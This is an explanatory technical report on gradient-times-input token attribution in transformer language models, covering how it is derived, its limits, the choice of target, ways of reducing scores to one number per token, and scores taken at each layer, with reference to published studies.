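# Measuring which input tokens a language model relies on with gradient times input, and how sparse that reliance is from layer to layer

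## What is being measured, and the parts of a language model it involves

Gradient times input is a method for working out which parts of an input a neural network relied on to produce an output. Researchers call this task input attribution. Applied to a language model, the method gives each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of a word) a score, and a high score should mark a token that mattered. People use it to find out which tokens a prediction depended on and whether there were only a few of them.

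In *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) concluded from such scores that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the total score, from the shallow layers to the deep ones. They also concluded that a token that becomes unimportant in an early layer stays unimportant in later ones.

If these findings are right, much of a long prompt is unnecessary, and a model could drop that part midway through its computation. But this conclusion depends on how well the score measures importance, and people mean at least three different things when they call a token important. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into a prediction.

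### From prompt to prediction

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a running sum, which suits this report well.

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token's place in the sequence is its position. A lookup table maps each token to its embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. In a mid-sized model, each embedding contains a few thousand numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore enters the network as 1,000 vectors.

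From there on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block computes a vector and adds it to the stream, then a feed-forward block computes another from the result and adds that too. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the vector at a position after 20 layers is the original embedding plus 40 added vectors.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention block has several heads. At a given position, each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of their vectors after a learned transformation, and adds the result to the stream. Causal masking excludes later positions so that during training the model can't see the word it has to predict. As a result, the first position can draw only on its own token,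 while the last can draw on the entire prompt.

Before each block, the model normalises the vector. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its components, giving it a standard length, and then multiplies each component by a learned weight. This changes only the block's copy of the vector, so the one in the stream keeps its length. Doubling the vector in the stream therefore doesn't change what the block computes.

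After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

For a token near the start of a prompt to influence the prediction, attention heads have to carry information from it to the last position, either directly or through positions in between. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued against using attention weights to measure this influence, even though the weights already give a number for each position. An attention weight measures how strongly one head at one layer drew on a vector, and by then that vector may contain information from several other tokens. The weight also leaves out whatever happens between that layer and the output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and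 Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also describe simple averages of attention weights as unreliable, although they got good results after using experiments that removed tokens to learn how much each head should count.

### What a gradient is, and why one pass is enough

The target is the number to be explained, such as the logit of the token the model predicted. If one component of one token's embedding changes by a tiny amount, the target changes slightly too. The change in the target divided by the change in the component is the derivative of the target with respect to that component, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for every component of every token's embedding. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) interprets a large derivative for an image as marking a place where the smallest change to the input has the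 greatest effect on the output. The same interpretation applies to text.

Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train these networks, computes the gradient for every token in one backward pass. Nudging each embedding component separately would be impractical, since 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding would require about 4.1 million runs. Backpropagation starts at the target and works back through the network one operation at a time. At each operation, the target's derivative with respect to the outputs has already been computed. Multiplying it by the operation's local derivative gives the target's derivative with respect to the inputs. Where one number feeds several later operations, backpropagation adds up the contributions from each. It passes through the residual stream at every layer on its way to the embeddings.

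One backward pass is enough only because the target is a single number derived from the model's final vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the response of the whole vector would take as many backward passes as the vector has components.

### Where the method came from

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to the pixels and drew its absolute size as a map. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had done something similar in 2010 for Bayesian classifiers. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to film reviews. Each word is represented by a vector, and they wanted one number per word, so they differentiated with respect to the word's entry in the dictionary. This gives the dot product of the gradient and the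 word's embedding, which is gradient times input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the plain gradient to short sentences such as "I hate the movie", where "hate" stood out. Papers differ on whom they credit with multiplying the gradient by the input. Ferrando and colleagues credit Denil and colleagues, as do Bastings and Filippova, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, credit a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who used it to sharpen image maps.

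Denil and colleagues also used the film reviews to show early on that a few parts of a text can be enough to classify it. They kept only the top-scored fifth of the sentences in each review and used a separate, simpler classifier to predict whether the review was positive. It was right 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on a random fifth of the sentences. The top-scored sentences were clearly more useful than random ones. But because a different classifier made the predictions, the result reflects how repetitive film reviews are as much as what the scored network relied on.

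### Sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removal

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish two of the meanings, sensitivity and contribution. Suppose a model predicts your capital in ten years as 1.05 times what you put into investment A plus 10 times what you put into investment B. The gradients, 1.05 for A and 10 for B, measure sensitivity, which is how much the prediction grows with each extra dollar invested. They are the same however much you invest. If you put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, multiplying each gradient by its input gives the contributions to the final $115,000, which are $105,000 from A and $10,000 from B. This reverses the ranking. (The paper prints B's contribution as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.)

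*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem* makes the same complaint about plain gradients with a regression example.

The example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) has three variables with linear effects, and the gradient is close to one for each of them whatever its value. For text, Bastings and Filippova distinguish a model's sensitivity at a position from whether the word there mattered to this prediction, which depends on the vector that was actually there.

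Ancona and colleagues call gradient times input a "global" method, whereas *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "local". Both labels are reasonable. The gradient is local because it holds only for tiny changes around the actual input, but multiplying it by the input makes the method global in the sense that it treats the gradient as if it held all the way to a vector of zeros.

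The effect of removal is how much the target changes when you delete or blank out the token and run the model again. In the investment example, it equals the contribution because the model is linear. Language models are not linear, so the two can differ greatly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part, the slope is zero, so sensitivity and gradient times input are both zero, yet setting the input to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

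Li and colleagues found such a case in real text. Their simplest network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. The plain gradient emphasized the second clause and gave almost no weight to "I hate the movie". But when they gave the network the second clause alone, it classified it as positive with high confidence, so the very negative classification had relied on the words with low scores.

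The effect of removing an input also depends on what else you remove. If a prompt states a name twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, while deleting both makes the answer wrong. Ancona and colleagues suspected that white pixels in the middle of a handwritten zero similarly matter little one at a time but do matter as a group.

Of the three, removal comes closest to the user's question, since "did the prediction depend on this token" most naturally means "would it have been different without it". But removal takes one run for the full prompt and another for each token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,001 runs. Gradient times input needs only one forward and one backward pass, so people use it to approximate removal. The sparsity claim is doubtful wherever the two methods disagree.

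### Who uses the scores

Bastings and Filippova observe that the usual reader of such a map is a model's developer, often one trying to explain an error. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, built a tool for this and illustrate it with a prompt that recommends restaurant dishes. For a diner who likes cheese but cannot eat eggs, the model suggests quiche. The map highlights a line in one of the prompt's worked examples, which correctly says that onion soup contains the onions the customer dislikes. The error is in the next line, which reads "You have to try it" because of a copying mistake. The map helped the developer find the right part of the prompt, but the developer still had to work out what was wrong there.

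Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried something similar on a larger scale, applying a modified form of gradient times input to failures from four standard benchmarks. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The map showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did not count against writing a comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it did. The map alone exposed the fault in most of the instruction-following, coding and agent failures, but in far fewer of the mathematics ones. They also found that masking the top-scored tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error. This suggests that reliance is sparse, but the model may have used more tokens than the few that tipped its choice between two words. They also analysed only failures that could be corrected by swapping in one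 alternative token, which were between 17% and 41% of those collected, depending on the benchmark.

Another use is shortening prompts. In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) kept the top-scored 80% of tokens and dropped the rest. With one of their two scoring methods, Llama-3 70B's classification accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.8%, while its success rate on reasoning problems fell from 91.9% to 66.9%. With the other method, the success rate on reasoning problems fell only to 81.8%. The scores came from a small separate encoder, not from gradients in Llama, so the larger drop may reflect poor scores as well as a task that needs most of its words. In question answering, by contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pruning the less important parts of the supplied context improved the answers.

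Tao and colleagues had in mind dropping tokens inside the network to make it run faster. Attribution can also help repair the damage this causes. *T3R* (2026) prunes the input of models that control robots for speed, which loses some information about the scene. It then uses integrated gradients, a relative of gradient times input that averages the gradient over several steps, to pick out the top 30% of tokens, and steers the middle layers' attention towards the salient words of the instruction. The 30% was chosen in advance, so it is not evidence that 30% of the words matter.

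## Scoring each token with gradient times input

Gradient times input estimates how much the target would fall if a token's vector were set to zero, using only the target's slope at the actual prompt.

### Deriving the score

Call the target f, the embedding of one token x, and the gradient of the target with respect to that embedding g. All the other tokens stay as they are. A first-order Taylor expansion treats a function as a straight line near a point where its value and slope are known. If the embedding changes from x to x + d, then

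f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g · d

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the products. Zeroing the token means d = −x, which gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ g · x

The left side is the fall in the target, and the right side is gradient times input. A positive score predicts that zeroing the token would lower the target, and a negative score predicts a rise.

If a token scores 3, for example, shrinking its vector by 1% lowers the target by about 0.03. The method assumes that the target keeps falling at the same rate as the vector shrinks the rest of the way to zero.

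Zhang and Wang (2026) derive the error of this straight-line estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They studied changes to vectors inside the network, but the algebra is the same for an embedding. For a change d, the error is ½ dᵀHd plus a remainder that is at most proportional to the cube of the length of d. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Their reliability score is the size of ½ dᵀHd divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The estimate is usually sound when the score is near 0, but when the score is near 1, the missing curvature can change the estimate's size or even its sign. The check takes an extra backward pass for each vector, which is practical for the top few tokens but not for all 1,000 in a long prompt.

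They also found that the curvature of the changed neuron alone could not predict the error. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), and corrections based on the neuron alone were worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore arises later in the network and can't be detected from the token's own vector.

Extrapolating to zero is hard because the change is as long as the vector itself. Also, Zhang and Wang's smoothness assumption holds for normalisation layers only away from inputs with no variance, and a vector of zeros has no variance.

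The estimate also leaves out interactions between tokens. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the effect of zeroing a group of inputs is the sum of their first-order, higher-order and interaction terms. Gradient times input keeps only the first-order terms. Suppose the target is a × b, with a and b both equal to 1. Each gradient is 1, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, but zeroing both inputs lowers the target by only 1. Suppose instead that the target is a + b − ab, which equals 1 if either input is present. Both gradients are 0, so both inputs score 0, even though zeroing both still lowers the target by 1. This is one way a name stated twice could get low scores for both mentions.

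### The steps and what they cost

1. Run the model forward on the prompt and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose the target.
3. Backpropagate from the target to the embeddings, which gives one gradient vector per token.
4. Multiply each embedding by its gradient, component by component.
5. Reduce the products for each token to one number.
6. Sort the tokens by that number.

A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, but here it can take less time because the model's weights need no gradients. On one translation prompt, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a workstation graphics card. Even if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, scoring every token in a prompt takes only about as long as three forward passes. Memory can be a tighter limit than time on long prompts, since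 backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every layer.

### Integrated gradients with one step

The steps over which integrated gradients averages the gradient lie on a straight line from a baseline, often all zeros, to the actual prompt. The method then multiplies the average by the difference between the prompt and the baseline. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write the average as a sum over m points, the last of which is the actual prompt. With m = 1 only that point is left, and with a baseline of zeros the formula becomes gradient times input. (This depends on where the single point goes. If it were at the baseline, the formula would use the gradient at a prompt of zeros.)

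The extra steps bring the scores closer to completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the target on the prompt and the target on the baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the gap between the sum of the scores and this difference on Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With one step, which is gradient times input, the gap was 97% of the true difference for the base model and 128% for the version trained to follow instructions. With 256 steps, it was 18% and 21%. A gradient times input score therefore should not be read as a share of the target. The scores can still rank tokens well, since Nguyen found only a weak correlation between this gap and success in removal tests.

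More steps did not reliably reduce the gap on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. The median gap was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When the router switches a token to different blocks, the output jumps, and gradients don't capture the jump. With the router's choices frozen, the gap at 200 steps was 17%. Gradient times input also misses these jumps, because it uses a single gradient computed with the router's current choices held fixed.

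Integrated gradients with many steps also estimates a different quantity from gradient times input. It shrinks all the tokens together, so its scores divide up the drop in the model's output from blanking the whole prompt. A gradient times input score can estimate either a token's share of that drop or the drop from blanking that token alone, because the gradient at the actual prompt is the same whether one token changes or all of them do.

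### Attribution patching with a replacement of zero

Researchers who study the parts inside a model often use activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy one internal vector from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. One pair of prompts is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag. Each patch needs its own forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with an estimate:

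change in target ≈ (replacement vector − current vector) · gradient at the current vector

With zeros as the replacement, the right side is −x · g, so the estimated fall is x · g. Gradient times input is therefore attribution patching with a replacement of zero. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a replacement of zero needs one fewer forward pass. Nanda estimates that to patch every attention head at each of 100 positions in GPT-2 XL, attribution patching takes about 30,000 times less compute than real patching.

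The choice of replacement affects what the score means. *AtP* (2024) defines attribution patching so that every replacement comes from a real prompt, which excludes zeros because no real prompt would produce them. When the replacement is another word's vector, whatever the two vectors share cancels out, and the score reflects only the difference between the words. With zeros, nothing cancels, so any component common to all embeddings can raise or lower every token's score.

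Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small. They were good for the outputs of attention heads but bad for whole residual streams and the first feed-forward block. Nanda thinks this is because a linear estimate works best for small changes, and normalisation means that a change must be small relative to the rest of the stream. This suggests that gradient times input may also give poor estimates, since an embedding is the entire residual stream at its position before the first layer. Nanda also doubts that a straight line works well between embeddings, because there are only about 50,000 of them and the model never receives the points in between as input. Even so, the poor estimates for the residual stream showed roughly where the information was. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates and then checking the best ones with real patches, which seems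 right for token scores too.

### Choosing the target: logits and probabilities

The simplest target is the logit of the token the model predicted. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a prompt token that raised every logit by 2 could get a score of 2 without affecting the prediction.

The log-probability avoids this because anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out. It is the logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so its gradient is the gradient of the logit minus a probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. But as the probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and so do all the scores. With a fixed cutoff such as "below 0.01", nearly every token would then count as unimportant.

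With gradient times input, using the probability gives the same token ranking as using the log-probability. The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the probability, which is one number for the whole prompt, so every token's score changes by the same factor.

Nguyen found that rankings differed between logit, log-probability and probability, using integrated gradients on OLMoE with 120 trivia questions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47 between log-probability and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.62 between logit and probability. Log-probability and probability disagree because integrated gradients combines gradients along a path, and the probability changes along that path, which weights the steps differently. This disagreement doesn't carry over to a method that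 uses one gradient. The disagreement between logit and log-probability could carry over, though these figures don't show how large it would be.

### Why this token and not that one

A next-token prediction depends on several factors, such as grammar, topic and tone, and a single logit combines the evidence for all of them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input typically gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, which is "from" in this prompt. "From" matters because the verb after it should end in "-ing", but it matters equally for "crying" and "walking".

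Their alternative is to differentiate the target token's output minus that of another token, which they call the foil. The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when it is "walking". Logits and log-probabilities give the same difference, because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference for patching experiments for similar reasons. Patching effects mostly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and a log-probability can't separate a change that favours the right answer from one that raises right and wrong answers together.

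Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines the grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally agreed better with the known word than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage was usually larger when the known word was further from the prediction. The test checks whether the scores match a grammarian's expectations, and a model could get the grammar right in some other way. Still, the results are a reason to distrust single-logit rankings that favour the nearest words.

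The drawback is that somebody has to choose the foil, and each foil gives a different ranking of the input tokens. Tan and colleagues needed a procedure that would work on hundreds of failures. Their target is the earliest token at which the model departed from a correct answer. Four language models proposed this token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that corrects the answer when substituted for the target. Tan and colleagues dropped target-foil pairs whose logits differed by 1 or less, because changing the numerical precision alone can shift a logit difference by about 0.5.

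### Explaining the whole predicted distribution

Sometimes no single token is the right target. A line of poetry, for example, has many good translations, and the model may spread its probability over a dozen first words. The obvious target is then how much the whole distribution changes when a prompt token changes, usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

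Differentiating this divergence, however, gives every token a score of zero. When the prompt is unchanged, the new distribution is identical to the old one, so the divergence is zero. The divergence can't be negative, so this is its minimum, and the gradient there is also zero.

Liu and colleagues get round this by using the curvature of the valley. Call the model's final normalised vector y. For a small change e in y, the divergence is about ½ eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher information matrix. It can be computed directly from the probabilities p and the matrix W that turns y into logits:

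F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

A small movement of y changes the distribution most when it is along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. Fisher Scope holds this direction fixed and uses the component of y along it as the target. Because the target is a single number, one backward pass is enough to compute its gradient. The score for each token is the length of the gradient. A sign would mean nothing, since an eigenvector pointing the opposite way is equally valid.

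When the vocabulary has only two tokens, Fisher Scope uses the contrastive target without anyone having to specify the foil. In that case F reduces to p(1 − p) times the outer product of w₁ − w₂ with itself, where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W for the two tokens. Its leading direction is therefore w₁ − w₂, and the component of y along that direction is proportional to the difference between the two logits.

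With a full vocabulary, one direction covers only part of the change. On passages from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the leading direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten for about 65%. Each added direction requires another backward pass, and adding them barely improved the results of removal tests. Averaging over the whole vocabulary can also lower the scores of tokens that matter. When Liu and colleagues had a model continue a series of numbers, Fisher Scope gave weak scores to early numbers. They suspect this is because those numbers carry little information about the thousands of tokens that aren't numbers. For such tasks they prefer Temperature Scope, whose target is the length of y, which measures how sharply peaked the prediction is.

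### When the answer has many tokens

An answer of 50 tokens comes from 50 predictions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a separate classification with its own set of scores. This keeps the most detail but takes 50 backward passes.

It takes less compute to add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer, and it needs only one backward pass. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the signed scores equal the totals from 50 separate passes. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores, uses this sum to score the words of a multiple-choice question against each option. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same target, but it also estimates curvature and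 combines separate scores for each answer token, so the compute it needs grows roughly in line with the length of the answer. Tokens that the model was nearly certain of contribute almost nothing to such a sum, so the result mostly reflects the few uncertain ones.

The tokens a model has already generated are also inputs to its later predictions. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict what kind of word comes next, although "black" determines the meaning. Over the 120 trivia questions, 29% of the total absolute score went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to the markers of the chat format. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered.

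With gradient times input, the remedy is to leave out the answer's tokens and rank only the prompt tokens, whose scores stay the same. With integrated gradients, holding the answer fixed changes the integration path and therefore the prompt tokens' scores. Nguyen found a correlation of only 0.63 between the prompt-token rankings with and without the answer held fixed. Neither method measures how the prompt affects a word by influencing which words the model writes before it. If the prompt led the model to write "Le chien est", and that phrase then made "noir" more likely, the scores for "noir" omit this indirect effect. Using the whole answer as the target at least counts the prompt's effect on each word of the phrase.

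### Reducing each token to one number

After the multiplication, a token with a 4,096-component embedding has 4,096 products. Their sum is the signed score, the g · x of the derivation. The norm score is the length of the vector of products, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Some researchers skip the multiplication and use the length of the gradient alone, which measures sensitivity. The table shows all three calculations for three tokens with two components each.

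| Token | Vector | Gradient | Products | Signed score | Norm score | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1.0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

From highest to lowest, the signed score gives the order 3, 1, 2. The norm score gives 2, 3, 1, and the gradient length gives 2, 1, 3.

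Token 2 ranks last by signed score and first by the other two. Its first component raises the target by 1 and its second lowers it by 1, so its signed score is zero. This is the correct estimate for removing the whole token, because both effects disappear and the target doesn't change. But a zero score doesn't mean the model makes no use of the token. Replacing it with a word whose vector is (2, 0) would raise the target by 1, to first order. A real word can also combine evidence for and against a prediction. In a study of sparsity, the signed score would place such a token among the unimportant ones.

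The norm score detects token 2's effect but doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the target. If the gradient of token 3 were (−0.4, −0.3), its norm score would still be 0.36, although zeroing the token would now raise the target. The norm score also depends on the choice of axes. If you rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along token 2's vector, the vector becomes (2.24, 0). The gradient, which is at right angles to the vector, becomes (0, 1.12), so both products are zero. The norm score drops from 1.41 to 0, while the signed score and the gradient length stay the same. This matters because the axes can be arbitrary. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, you can rotate the internal vectors of a linear network and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the output. Real transformers are not linear throughout, so their axes are not entirely arbitrary,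 but a single axis of an embedding need not mean anything.

The gradient's length doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Liu and colleagues prove that it is proportional to the largest change in the target that a small nudge of fixed size to the token's vector could cause. But it ignores the vector's actual value. Token 1's gradient has a length of 0.92 almost entirely because of its second component, where the token's vector is zero.

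Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual classifiers the same sentence pairs in English and four other languages and checked whether matching words got similar scores. For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.72 when tokens were scored by the norm and only 0.06 when they were scored by the mean of the products, which ranks tokens exactly as the signed score does. This is weaker evidence for the norm score than it looks, because a method that uses only the size of a layer's activations, with no gradient, reached 0.70. So scores can agree across languages while containing no information about how the prediction depends on each word. Blanking out part of the input and measuring the effect, which is much closer to what the scores are supposed to estimate, reached only 0.15. The norm score could be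 consistent simply because some words have large vectors in every language.

According to the derivation, the signed score estimates the effect of removing a token. The norm score is more useful as a warning. When the norm score is large and the signed score is near zero, the products are cancelling, and it is safest to remove the token and run the model again.

### What to state so that others can reproduce the ranking

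Papers use the same name for different scores. In *ABLE* and in Yin and Neubig's paper, gradient times input is the signed score, while Liu and colleagues' Input × Gradient baseline is the norm score. Papers also compute the length of the plain gradient differently. Yin and Neubig add up the absolute values of its components, as does *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), while Liu and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares.

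Tokens with signed scores can be sorted by value or by absolute value. A token with a score of −5 comes last when sorted by value and probably first when sorted by absolute value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which looks for important connections inside a model, uses absolute values. That makes sense for measuring reliance, because a token that strongly opposes a prediction still affects it.

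Nguyen proposes that every attribution should specify five things: the number being differentiated, what stays fixed, which output it explains, how the model generates its text, and which tokens can receive a score. For gradient times input, a usable description also needs:

- the exact model, its numerical precision and the full prompt, including the chat-format markers
- the foil, if there is one, and how the researchers chose it
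- the layer at which they took the vectors, and the replacement value if it isn't zero
- the reduction, including which kind of length
- whether they sorted by value or by size, and whether they left out any tokens, such as the first

For the sentence about John and Mary, the description of the setup could read: "We ran GPT-2 Small at 32-bit precision. The target was the logit of Mary minus the logit of John at the last position. We computed signed gradient times input on the token embeddings, with zero as the replacement. We included all prompt tokens and sorted them by the absolute value of their scores."

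## Taking the score at every layer

The scores so far come from the embeddings, before the first layer. Backpropagation goes through every layer to reach the embeddings, so the same backward pass can also score the vectors inside the network. This method, called gradient times activation, gives one score for each position at each layer. With these scores, we can check whether reliance gets sparser with depth and whether an unimportant token stays unimportant in later layers.

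### Recording, backpropagating and multiplying

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) takes the score at each layer k by treating the vectors at all positions after that layer as the input, and the remaining layers as the function that computes the target from them. At layer 0, before any block has run, this is ordinary gradient times input.

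The procedure is almost the same as for the embeddings. During the forward pass, you also store the residual stream after every layer and set the software to keep the gradients there, which it normally discards after use. After the backward pass, you multiply and reduce as before, but at every position and layer.

Geva and colleagues used the logit of the predicted token as the target and took the norm score. They then divided the scores at each layer by their total, so each layer's scores add up to 1. For a ten-token prompt in their 48-layer GPT-2, the result is a table with 49 rows and ten columns.

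In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use the signed version to decide which tokens of a model's written-out reasoning to keep when they train it to reason more briefly. They point out that the obvious procedure would need a separate backward pass for each position and layer, but that one pass is enough if they store the gradients along the way. This mainly requires extra memory. With 1,000 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the stored vectors and their gradients each contain about 131 million numbers, and together they take up roughly half a gigabyte at two bytes per number.

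Geva and colleagues warn that you must capture both the vector and its gradient after the attention and feed-forward outputs have been added to the stream. Suppose the stream plus the attention output is (3, 0), the feed-forward block adds (0, 1), and the gradient after the addition is (1, 1). The stream is then (3, 1), and the signed score of the position is 3 + 1 = 4. If the code records the output of the feed-forward block instead, it gets the same gradient, because addition passes gradients through unchanged, but it multiplies that gradient by (0, 1) and gives a score of 1, which covers only that block's contribution. Geva and colleagues consider where to record especially important for GPT-J, which computes its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. After each layer, they added a dummy operation that returns its input unchanged, and recorded there.

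By the same Taylor expansion as before, the signed score estimates how far the target would fall if you set one position's vector to zero after one layer and let the later layers run normally. Zhao and colleagues compared these estimates with real interventions in Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems. When they shrank a vector by a given fraction, the median fall in the answer's log-probability was within about 10% of the prediction. This test covered only eight reasoning chains, and only the quarter of token-layer pairs where zeroing the vector had the largest effect. In a broader check, 72% of the tokens in the top 30% by estimated score were also in the top 30% by real zeroing, compared with 30% expected by chance. The ranking is therefore informative, but more than a quarter of the tokens it selected were not among those with the largest measured effects.

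### What a position stands for at depth

At layer 0, the vector at position 5 contains only the fifth token and any information about its place in the sequence. After one attention block, it also contains information from positions 1 to 4. After 20 layers, it mixes what the attention heads brought in with what the feed-forward blocks computed from it. A score at layer 20 therefore applies to the position, not to the token that was originally there.

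In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which Geva and colleagues use, "Music" comes after "Beats", so its position can collect information about the whole name. If a later attention head carries that information from "Music" to the last position, "Beats" can have a low score at layer 20 because the answer no longer depends on the vector at its position. The model would still give a different answer without "Beats" in the prompt.

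So if a position's score falls to zero at layer 10 and stays there, the model may never have used the word at that position, or it may have already moved the word's information elsewhere. In either case, the position can be dropped from layer 10 onward. But only an unused word can be safely deleted from the prompt, because deleting the other kind would remove its information before the model could move it.

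Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tried to convert deep scores back into word scores. They worked with RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words and that they used as a classifier. It was trained with an output layer, the language-model head, that turns the final vector at each position into probabilities over the vocabulary. Their method applies this head to the vectors of a middle layer:

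1. Compute gradient times activation at the chosen layer.
2. Pass the vector at each position through the head to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
3. Keep only the probabilities of words that occur in the input, and read them as the influence of each word on that position.
4. Share out each position's score among the words in proportion to these probabilities, counting only the words that rank highest for that position.
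5. Add up what each word receives, with negative totals set to zero.

For example, if the vector at position 7 gives "terrible" a probability of 0.6 and "plot" a probability of 0.1, "terrible" gets six times as much of that position's score as "plot", even if "plot" was the seventh word.

They tested the word scores on film-review sentences by starting from a fully masked input and revealing the highest-scored words first. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.867 with scores from layer 7 of 12, 0.797 with scores from the embeddings and 0.748 with a random order. When they masked words instead, the areas were 0.609, 0.713 and 0.77 respectively, where lower is better. On news articles, scores from their best layer again beat those from the embeddings, but Shapley values, which require many runs of the model, did better still.

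These results suggest that middle layers contain useful information about which words matter for a classification. They are weaker evidence that the mapping is correct. Hou and Castanon highlight the layers that did best in the same tests, and they only conjecture that a head trained on the last layer can decode earlier ones. A vector may also contain information from a word without making that word probable. All occurrences of a word share one score because the head outputs only one value per vocabulary item.

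The method doesn't carry over directly to models that write text from left to right. RoBERTa's head learned to recover the word at each position, whereas GPT-2's head learned to predict the next word. Given "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2's head would tend to produce words that could follow each position, such as "Apple" at the end, and most of these aren't in the prompt. For such models, it is safer to treat scores from deep layers as scores of positions, and to answer questions about words by scoring the embeddings or removing words from the input.

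### Why one position has everything after the last layer

After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position alone. No attention blocks remain to carry information from other positions, so changing their final vectors can't change the target, and the gradient at those positions is exactly zero.

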